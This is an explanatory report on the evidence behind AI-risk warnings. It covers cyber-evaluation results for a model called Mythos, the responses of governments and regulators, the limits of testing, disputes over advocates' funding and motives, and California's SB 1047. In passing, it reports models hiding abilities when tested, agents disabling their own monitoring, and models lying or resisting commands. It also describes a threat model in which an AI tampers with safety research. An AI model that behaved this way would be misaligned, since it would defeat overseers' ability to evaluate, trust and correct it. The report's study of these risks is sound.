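| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete hijacks in a set of open-source programs | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Full takeovers in The Last Ones | 0 | 3 of 10 attempts |

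The first two rows are Anthropic's results and the others are the institute's. Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Still, an attacker who faces no penalty for failing doesn't need a high rate. At 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts works is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent.

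Anthropic restricted Mythos to a group of companies that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use so that these organisations could find and repair flaws before other developers had similar models (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic was most worried that Mythos could combine several small exploits into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

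But no threshold triggered the decision. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the company had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged that catastrophic risk remained low. So executives made the best-known decision to result from a capability evaluation by using their own judgement about alarming results. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares this with 2019, when OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 as a general precaution because nobody knew what a fluent text generator might do. With Mythos, Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs.

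### What governments did about it

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to a meeting on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models. Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders that Friday. The British results were not out yet when Bessent and Powell called the meeting, so they relied on Anthropic's findings and whatever the company had told officials in private.

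This administration was unlikely to trust Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk and was fighting in court that same week. Some of Bloomberg's sources said that Powell's presence signalled concern about the whole financial system, separate from that dispute. Officials still acted on Anthropic's warning, which suggests that the content of the warning had some influence on them.

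In London, ministers relied more on the government's own test. On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote to business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. They added that, by the institute's assessment, frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. At the new rate capabilities would grow eightfold in a year instead of almost threefold, although the ministers didn't explain what unit was doubling. They asked boards to discuss the threat, install updates, back up their data and sign up for free government warnings, and acknowledged that firms needed the same measures against ordinary hackers.

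A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited the same evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, and called Mythos "incrementally more capable". Both descriptions have some basis, since the institute had reported continued improvement on the isolated exercises and significant improvement on the simulated network. Test results leave officials less room for interpretation than predictions do, but officials still have to choose how to describe them.

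The American response went further on 2 June, when Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using the process to create a licensing requirement.

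Accounts differ on how much Mythos changed the White House's approach to AI. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes a White House that reversed course after the April announcement. PPC Land (2026) notes that Trump was reviving, in voluntary form, a kind of review he had abolished 17 months earlier. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that concern about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach". Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, and that the White House dropped it after companies complained. The evidence was enough to get an order from an administration that disliked regulating AI, but not to get a binding one over the industry's objections.

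Others brought Mythos into arguments they were already having. A letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 3 June, cited the model as a reason to stop cutting the number of bank examiners. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group convened by the Bank of England decided on 22 April that British finance was "prepared".

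### Why officials could use it

Banks and software companies already pay people to break into their systems and report what they find. A test of Mythos was the same exercise, with an AI model doing the breaking in. Bank regulators could also treat the result as a familiar kind of risk, since they already made banks hold capital against cyberattacks. Anyone could tell a bank to update its software without first forming a view on superintelligence.

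The tests were also repeatable. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that Britain's institute had been running the same tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos directly with earlier models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos, tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts. The 22-word statement on extinction allows no similar comparison, because an official can only ask the signatories whether they still believe it.

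Anthropic's system card allows a closer comparison because it contains two warnings. The first was that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. The second was that the world seemed on track to build superhuman systems without adequate safety measures across the industry, which Anthropic called "alarming". Ministers, central bankers and the president responded to the first. Neither the British letter nor Trump's order mentions superhuman AI, loss of control or extinction. Since both warnings came from the same company on the same date, the evidence and the kind of harm must explain much of the difference, though the two are hard to separate. Cyberattacks are also more immediate and familiar, and asking firms to install updates costs a government almost nothing.

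Some officials had adopted the language of testing before Mythos appeared. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments as practical ways to prevent serious failures. He also admitted that global frameworks for managing the risk were immature and had few quantitative benchmarks.

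### Sorting risks by their evidence

The report separates risks that have already caused documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish the kinds of evidence behind each claim. Criminals have been shown to use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but there is little systematic data on how often. The evidence on manipulation includes experiments in which text written by AI could persuade people as well as text written by humans, while the evidence on cyberattacks includes companies' analyses of real operations by criminals and groups linked to states.

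Biological weapons are different because part of the evidence is a lack of proof that models are safe. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices make such weapons. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the developers did not wait for the proof of danger that a sceptic would ask for.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Officials may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. O'Shaughnessy and the advocates had disagreed about the same problem in 2023. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helped so many governments take part. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out subjects such as bias and copyright that the previous edition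 had covered.

### What a score leaves out

The AI Security Institute stressed that the simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders and that Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether well-defended systems were at risk. The security technologist Bruce Schneier warned, according to The Record, that early claims about Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, as similar claims about earlier tools had.

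*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, is the most careful outside check. The group combined about fifteen tests into a single index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits a flaw somebody has already described. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 262 per cent above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million in free use, and more searching would turn up more flaws even with an older model. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools the maintainers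 had used before.

Scores also depend on how much effort the testers put in. Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better. A success is therefore much more informative than a failure. In April Mythos failed at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The institute cautioned that this didn't prove the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A month later the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three attempts out of ten.

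The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners already had that version, and Epoch AI dates their access to 7 April. The British ministers had therefore quoted a test of a weaker model than the one already in use at some of the world's largest companies. Chance alone could explain the gap between the two results for The Last Ones, three in ten and six in ten, but the success at Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss.

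A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues say that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes such behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing and calls for evaluations that still work when a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). A model that fails to break into a network may be hiding its ability, but one that succeeds has shown that it can, unless it exploited a loophole in the scoring. Tests of good behaviour are far more exposed to the problem, because a model may behave well only when it knows it is being watched.

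Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, which built the model they tested. More than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found were still unrepaired, so they could not publish the details. To make their claims checkable, they published cryptographic hashes of some findings, which are short codes computed from a document that reveal whether it is later changed. They also paid outside experts to review 198 reports, and in 89 per cent of them the experts agreed exactly with the model's rating of how serious the flaw was. Both steps are useful, but Anthropic chose what to test and when to publish. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, accuses the company of missing a deadline in its own policy for explaining the model's risks.

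Government testing doesn't automatically solve this. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Trump's order the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders can't repeat a secret test, and repeatability was much of what made this evidence persuasive. Still, there are decent reasons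 to keep a cyber test secret, since developers could train their models to pass it and attackers could learn from it. Other parts of the government are more open. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks under a partnership with the American testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Finally, tests become less informative as models improve. Mythos scored so highly on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. The company fell back on trends and on reports from its own staff, which it described as "inherently subjective". Britain's institute plans harder simulations with active defenders. Until such tests are available, officials will have the weakest evidence about the most capable models, where they need it most.

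### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers taught sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and her teachers thought she had invented a new word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim, hoping to show that apes could make sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made. Terrace published his doubts in 1979, and the field never fully recovered.

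Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, saw the same habits in research on whether AI models "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argued that both groups of researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. It called for proper control conditions and more care with words like "wants" and "pretends". The GPT-4 story is a good example of these problems. It is a single striking exchange, retold without the researcher's suggestions, and it easily leads listeners to picture a cunning machine.

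The comparison with ape research is fair to only some of the tests. Researchers can rerun the same scenario on a model a thousand times with one word changed, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. The shutdown experiments by Google DeepMind and by Biyani and colleagues varied the conditions in this way, which gave them controls that the ape researchers lacked. But Uuk and colleagues' doubts about whether laboratory results carry over to ordinary use still apply.

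Another reply is that the tests serve a different purpose from Terrace's research, which asked whether the chimpanzee Nim had language. A security officer who learns that an agent disables its own monitoring has a problem whether or not the agent "intends" anything. A single case is enough to prove that this can happen, so an anecdote can serve as a warning. But it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or whether it would persist in a more capable model, and arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on those claims.

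Cyber tests mostly avoid the problem of interpretation that affected studies of chimpanzee sign language, because testers can check whether the model controls the machine at the end. This is another reason governments acted faster on Mythos than on scheming.

### From a result to a catastrophe

Even if every number about Mythos is right, predicting a national disaster also requires assuming that hostile people will obtain a similar model, that defenders won't repair their systems in time, that an attack will spread from one company to many, and that the damage will outlast the repairs. None of these assumptions follows from a score, but they are ordinary claims that officials can check against past attacks. Mengesha cites work suggesting that even sophisticated evaluations miss how such risks develop when attackers adapt.

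A claim that AI could cause extinction needs more than test results. In a separate report on Mythos, Anthropic considered how a model used inside a company might tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later disaster more likely. Testers can measure whether a model has the access and skill to do this, and whether it sometimes disobeys, but they can't measure the later disaster. Anthropic therefore had to describe a threat model, a reasoned account of how one event would lead to another. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) also reasons beyond the test results, but less cautiously. The essay argues from Mythos, and from tests in which models lied or resisted commands, to the end of life on Earth. For the last step, it relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that a machine's goals will prove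 incompatible with ours.

Theory also influences the choice of what to test. ARC checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself because theorists had argued that a machine might try to. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. This turns I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into something a company can try to measure. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not reached that threshold, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

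## Were the warnings dismissed because of who made and funded them?

The 22-word statement on extinction relied on its signatories' reputations, and from 2023 critics attacked this weakness. Some said that the worry about extinction came from an eccentric ideology. Others said that a wealthy foundation's money had won it attention in Washington, or that talk of doom was good for the AI industry. These charges concern motive, so they don't settle whether AI could escape human control or whether the theoretical argument for that risk is sound.

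### Seven beliefs and an acronym

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that people will settle space and create new kinds of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and longtermists consider improving the long-run future a key moral priority of our time.

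*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the pair's argument. They trace much of the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and say that AGI's supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Their best evidence is historical. Torres, who had spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg belonged to these circles before they co-founded DeepMind. Torres also said that Sam Altman credits Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both joined the transhumanist discussion group of the 1990s, which also fits this account.

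Torres also objected to the vocabulary. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and some longtermists think this potential includes redesigning our species. They may also count our "posthuman" descendants as part of humanity. On those definitions, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction, and a world in which people never changed could count as a catastrophe. Torres advised policymakers to find out what advocates mean by such words. This is sensible advice for anyone reading the philosophy, but hardly anyone would take "extinction" in the 22-word statement to mean anything except people dying.

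Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the term “TESCREAL” helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives, yet both expect the future to become very strange very quickly. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, though many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Most people who worry about AI also expect advanced AI well before 2100, so they don't need to appeal to trillions of future people to justify their concern.

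Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. This is slightly too strong, since someone who put the chance at one in a billion would need to care a great deal about future generations before spending much on it. But it holds for the probabilities that advocates usually give. Torres, for example, has rejected longtermism but still supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

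The history explains why this group took up the argument early and stayed with it when others thought it foolish, but it has no bearing on whether the argument's premises are true.

### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

On 13 October 2023 Politico published the most detailed version of the capture charge. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, followed the money of Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. Most of its funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The article lists these grants:

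| Recipient | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million and $42 million | Before its launch in 2019, and in 2021 |
| Horizon fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
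| RAND, a think tank, for research on AI and biosecurity | $5.5 million and $10 million | April and May 2023 |

These add up to about $150 million, of which almost two-thirds went to CSET. The smallest sum, which paid the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, caused the most trouble. By the time of the article, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's chief allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

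American law lets non-profits pay such salaries, and other groups do it too. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that the arrangement hid where the money came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

Bordelon also reported that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Alstott asked recipients to keep the document and its attribution "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman said he did so because the plan was unfinished. In September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

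Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 described suitable candidates as people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that no particular worldview was expected.

It is harder to say whether licensing would have rewarded the donors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI, ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy and sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit. His foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights,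 thought that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would protect the leading firms. He was probably right about a licence required to compete. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, which doesn't fit the idea that the foundation was lobbying on Anthropic's behalf.

The reporting shows that people funded by one donor had unusual access, and that some of the donor's interests were hard for outsiders to see. It doesn't show that any senator changed position because of a fellow. Blumenthal had also heard Altman recommend licences in person. Supporters and critics both told Politico that the fellowships filled a gap, because Congress had so few staff who understood the technology.

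The British evidence is thinner. Bordelon gave Britain one sentence, writing that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated its efforts to regulate advanced AI. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a campaign report, points out that one of Sunak's advisers was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, a company whose investors included two founders of DeepMind. That is a commercial tie to an AI company and is not evidence of an ideological one. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, acknowledged complaints about the summit's narrow guest list but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. Sunak then promised not to rush to regulate. A critic could call that a favour to industry, but it was not what advocates of licensing wanted.

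### The charge changes sides

The view that the field had one funder soon became outdated. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 as Britain, Canada and others set up institutes. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, remained a very large funder. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the foundation's spending on the risks of advanced AI at more than $205 million since January 2024, and discloses that the foundation is Transformer's main funder.

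In 2023, critics of this funding mostly wanted more regulation of the harms AI was already causing. Two years later, David Sacks, a White House adviser who wanted less regulation, made the same complaint. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a worldwide campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. The poll can't isolate the effect of a foundation's grants, because the two countries have different governments, newspapers and economies, and their answers could differ that much for many reasons.

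Two months earlier, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch had attacked the same movement from the opposite direction. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argued that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley and its political allies, especially in the Trump administration, where Sacks worked. Each critic placed the movement in the opposing political camp, which suggests that at least one of them had misjudged whose interests it served. AlgorithmWatch did say that it took long-term risks seriously and objected only to treating AGI as the sole concern.

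### Is doom good for business?

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) appeared the day after the extinction statement and questioned the sincerity of the people who signed it. It argued that if company leaders really believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Altman and Amodei could answer that they feared later systems, or that less careful rivals would carry on without them, though the second answer is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building.

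Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued more broadly that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to develop one, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editors also complained that doomsday talk let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They called the scientists' concerns a "magician's sleight of hand" that drew attention away from real problems.

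When Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, the charge of self-interest resurfaced. In the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She didn't claim to know whether the executives were sincere, but argued that talk of extinction is convenient for them either way.

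Ball also blamed journalists in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect that October. He thought they had hardly questioned the warnings because they assumed the people making the technology must know best. Ball noted that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." This is a fair criticism of the interview, but it would apply equally if Hinton had said the chance was zero.

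### Price's answer to Nature

Huw Price, the philosopher who had quoted I. J. Good to the White House in 2016, first answered Nature in July with *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). The journal later printed a letter from Price and Connelly. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), Price then set out the principle he thought the editors had missed: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously.

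Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather made the seals in its booster rockets unsafe, managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion. If a precaution costs the same in both cases and we simply multiply each loss by its probability, the AI risk deserves attention at a probability more than a billion times lower. As a rough guide to acceptable risk, Price uses airlines, which have about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

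A person who wants precautions therefore needs to show only that the danger is plausible, while one who wants to dismiss it has to be extremely confident. Price didn't claim that the danger was real, and he acknowledged major figures on both sides, but he thought Nature could not possibly have had the expertise to be so sure.

This is a good answer to the editors' contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and "actual risks", but it is less useful to an official because, like Sunak's version of the argument, it applies to any imaginable disaster. Challenger is also a case where the warning turned out to be right, and people seldom remember the warnings that were wrong. The principle also doesn't answer Nature's other complaint, that talk of doom has harmful effects of its own, which can be true even if the danger is real.

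Price was more careful than most about motives. He wrote that decision-makers should filter out attacks on the character of people who give warnings, unless the attack "bears on the credibility of the advice". That exception would allow many such attacks on the extinction statement's signatories, because the statement offered only their credibility in its support. A critic could question Price's motives too, since he had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but readers can check his reasoning about probabilities without knowing he held that post.

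### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction claim as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

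| Alleged effect | Their main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is the simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate debate and ask to regulate themselves | Powerful industries have always done this. Tobacco and energy companies did it by playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | They also respond to present harms. Google withdrew an image generator that produced biased pictures |
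| Politicians write laws for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also rejected the second premise, because attention is not always fixed and worry about one danger of AI can lead people to notice others. They concluded that the charge was largely unsupported, but that some distraction was possible. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do a lot for fairness but nothing to prevent extinction, so a government with a limited budget would have to choose between the two goals.

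Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Readers can check the argument's steps for themselves, and most are sound. The argument is weakest in its examples, which come from a governor and from President Biden's executive order, while the critics were most worried about Congress. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that legislators there might give technology "one shot" before moving on. Legislatures do have limited time, and California's deepfake laws don't show what Congress would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. It is easier to find out whether newspaper readers lose interest in present harms, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

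### Who believed it before there was money in it?

Alexander (2026) answered the charge that the warnings were marketing in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* on 15 October 2026, arguing first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, campaign about the danger and don't work for a major AI company. LeCun, who runs a company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

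Alexander also looks at what the executives said before they became executives. A 62-page record of a conversation in October 2013 shows Dario Amodei debating strategy on AI risk with Yudkowsky, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry and OpenAI did not exist. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he publicly worried about an arms race between companies. These concerns are unlikely to have been invented as a sales pitch, since he voiced them years before there was anything to sell.

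Other evidence supports the same conclusion. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were attacking safety advocates as "doomers". A company that saw fear as advertising would have little reason to fund those attacks. Even Lennard mentioned that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, although a few days of trading can't show how the warnings affect a company's value over several years.

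Alexander argues convincingly that the warnings were not a deliberate plot. The argument is much weaker against Lennard, who had set aside the question of sincerity, because a sincere warning can still benefit the person who gives it. Transformer describes how company leaders say that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then present their own safety research as the reason they should build it before someone worse does.

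His evidence also helps a different group of critics, because Amodei's 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky is the kind of connection that Torres and Gebru describe. If company leaders had believed in the danger for years, they weren't inventing it to sell products, but their belief came from a small community with its own assumptions. Critics who accuse them of both cynical marketing and sincere fanaticism need to explain how the two are compatible.

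### Who checked the work?

A more practical worry was that the people warning about AI mostly checked one another's work. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field of AI safety forms its beliefs. They argue that several overlapping groups had merged through online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforced each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from the same movement, join an AI company, and post safety research on forums whose readers had followed a similar path.

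Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that the community did not make a habit of disclosure. She and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Some computer science professors had also accepted money from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, and saw it as just another grant. Hiding a connection is usually a mistake for someone who wants to be trusted, because a reporter who discovers it has a better story than if it had been disclosed.

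Publishing without peer review was faster, but the field gave up the trust that review brings. The fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months in the field is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor who shares the community's concerns, said that until quite recently most academics had considered the field "very fringe". *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, a LessWrong discussion among people inside the movement, lists too little contact with academia and being too quick to dismiss AI ethicists.

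*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on making AI behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded all the papers himself, and the pilot had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, which may do no better.

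Legislators raised this weakness in December 2023, when members of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was about to fund research through the new American institute for AI safety. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism by subject experts (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023). They asked the agency to award money openly and on scientific merit. The members doubted that anyone independent had checked the research, a problem researchers can fix by publishing where critics will read it. They did not accuse anyone of bad faith or say that the danger was imaginary.

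### The backlash of September 2026

Attacks on the motives of safety advocates multiplied online after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought extinction back into the news. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, claims that the AI industry promoted these attacks. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from the social network X, identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". Posts on all nine themes rose sharply right after the resignation.

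Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups such as Leading the Future. He is active in this fight on the side of the safety advocates, and his method can't prove coordination. He searched for people making these attacks, so he was bound to find them, and hundreds of unconnected people may post about the same news on the same day. He concedes that some of the loudest critics had no known industry ties and that safety groups run well-funded campaigns too. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had paid for 30 projects by online creators and others as of April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

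His evidence does show that people with a financial interest in avoiding regulation were questioning other people's financial interests, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. One of the nine themes was that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary, which is an ordinary policy argument that needs an answer regardless of who posts it.

Johnston records that the White House also reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", around the time that Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Together with Sacks's remarks a year earlier, this is the clearest case of officials themselves attacking the motives behind the warnings. Earlier officials had mostly objected to the argument, dismissing superintelligence as distant or, by Brookings's account, speculative. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's critics complained that lawmakers believed the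 warnings too readily. Sacks had long opposed regulating AI, so the foundation's grants probably gave him a new way to attack the warnings more than a reason to stop believing them.

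## What survived when governments turned away from AI safety in 2024 and 2025?

California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and the US vice-president told an international summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety. Yet by the end of that year California and New York both had laws on catastrophic risk from AI, and the two institutes were still testing models for dangerous abilities.

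### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the vetoed bill, known as SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The central term in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is "critical harm", which means any of the following, if a model causes it or makes it materially easier:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
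- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

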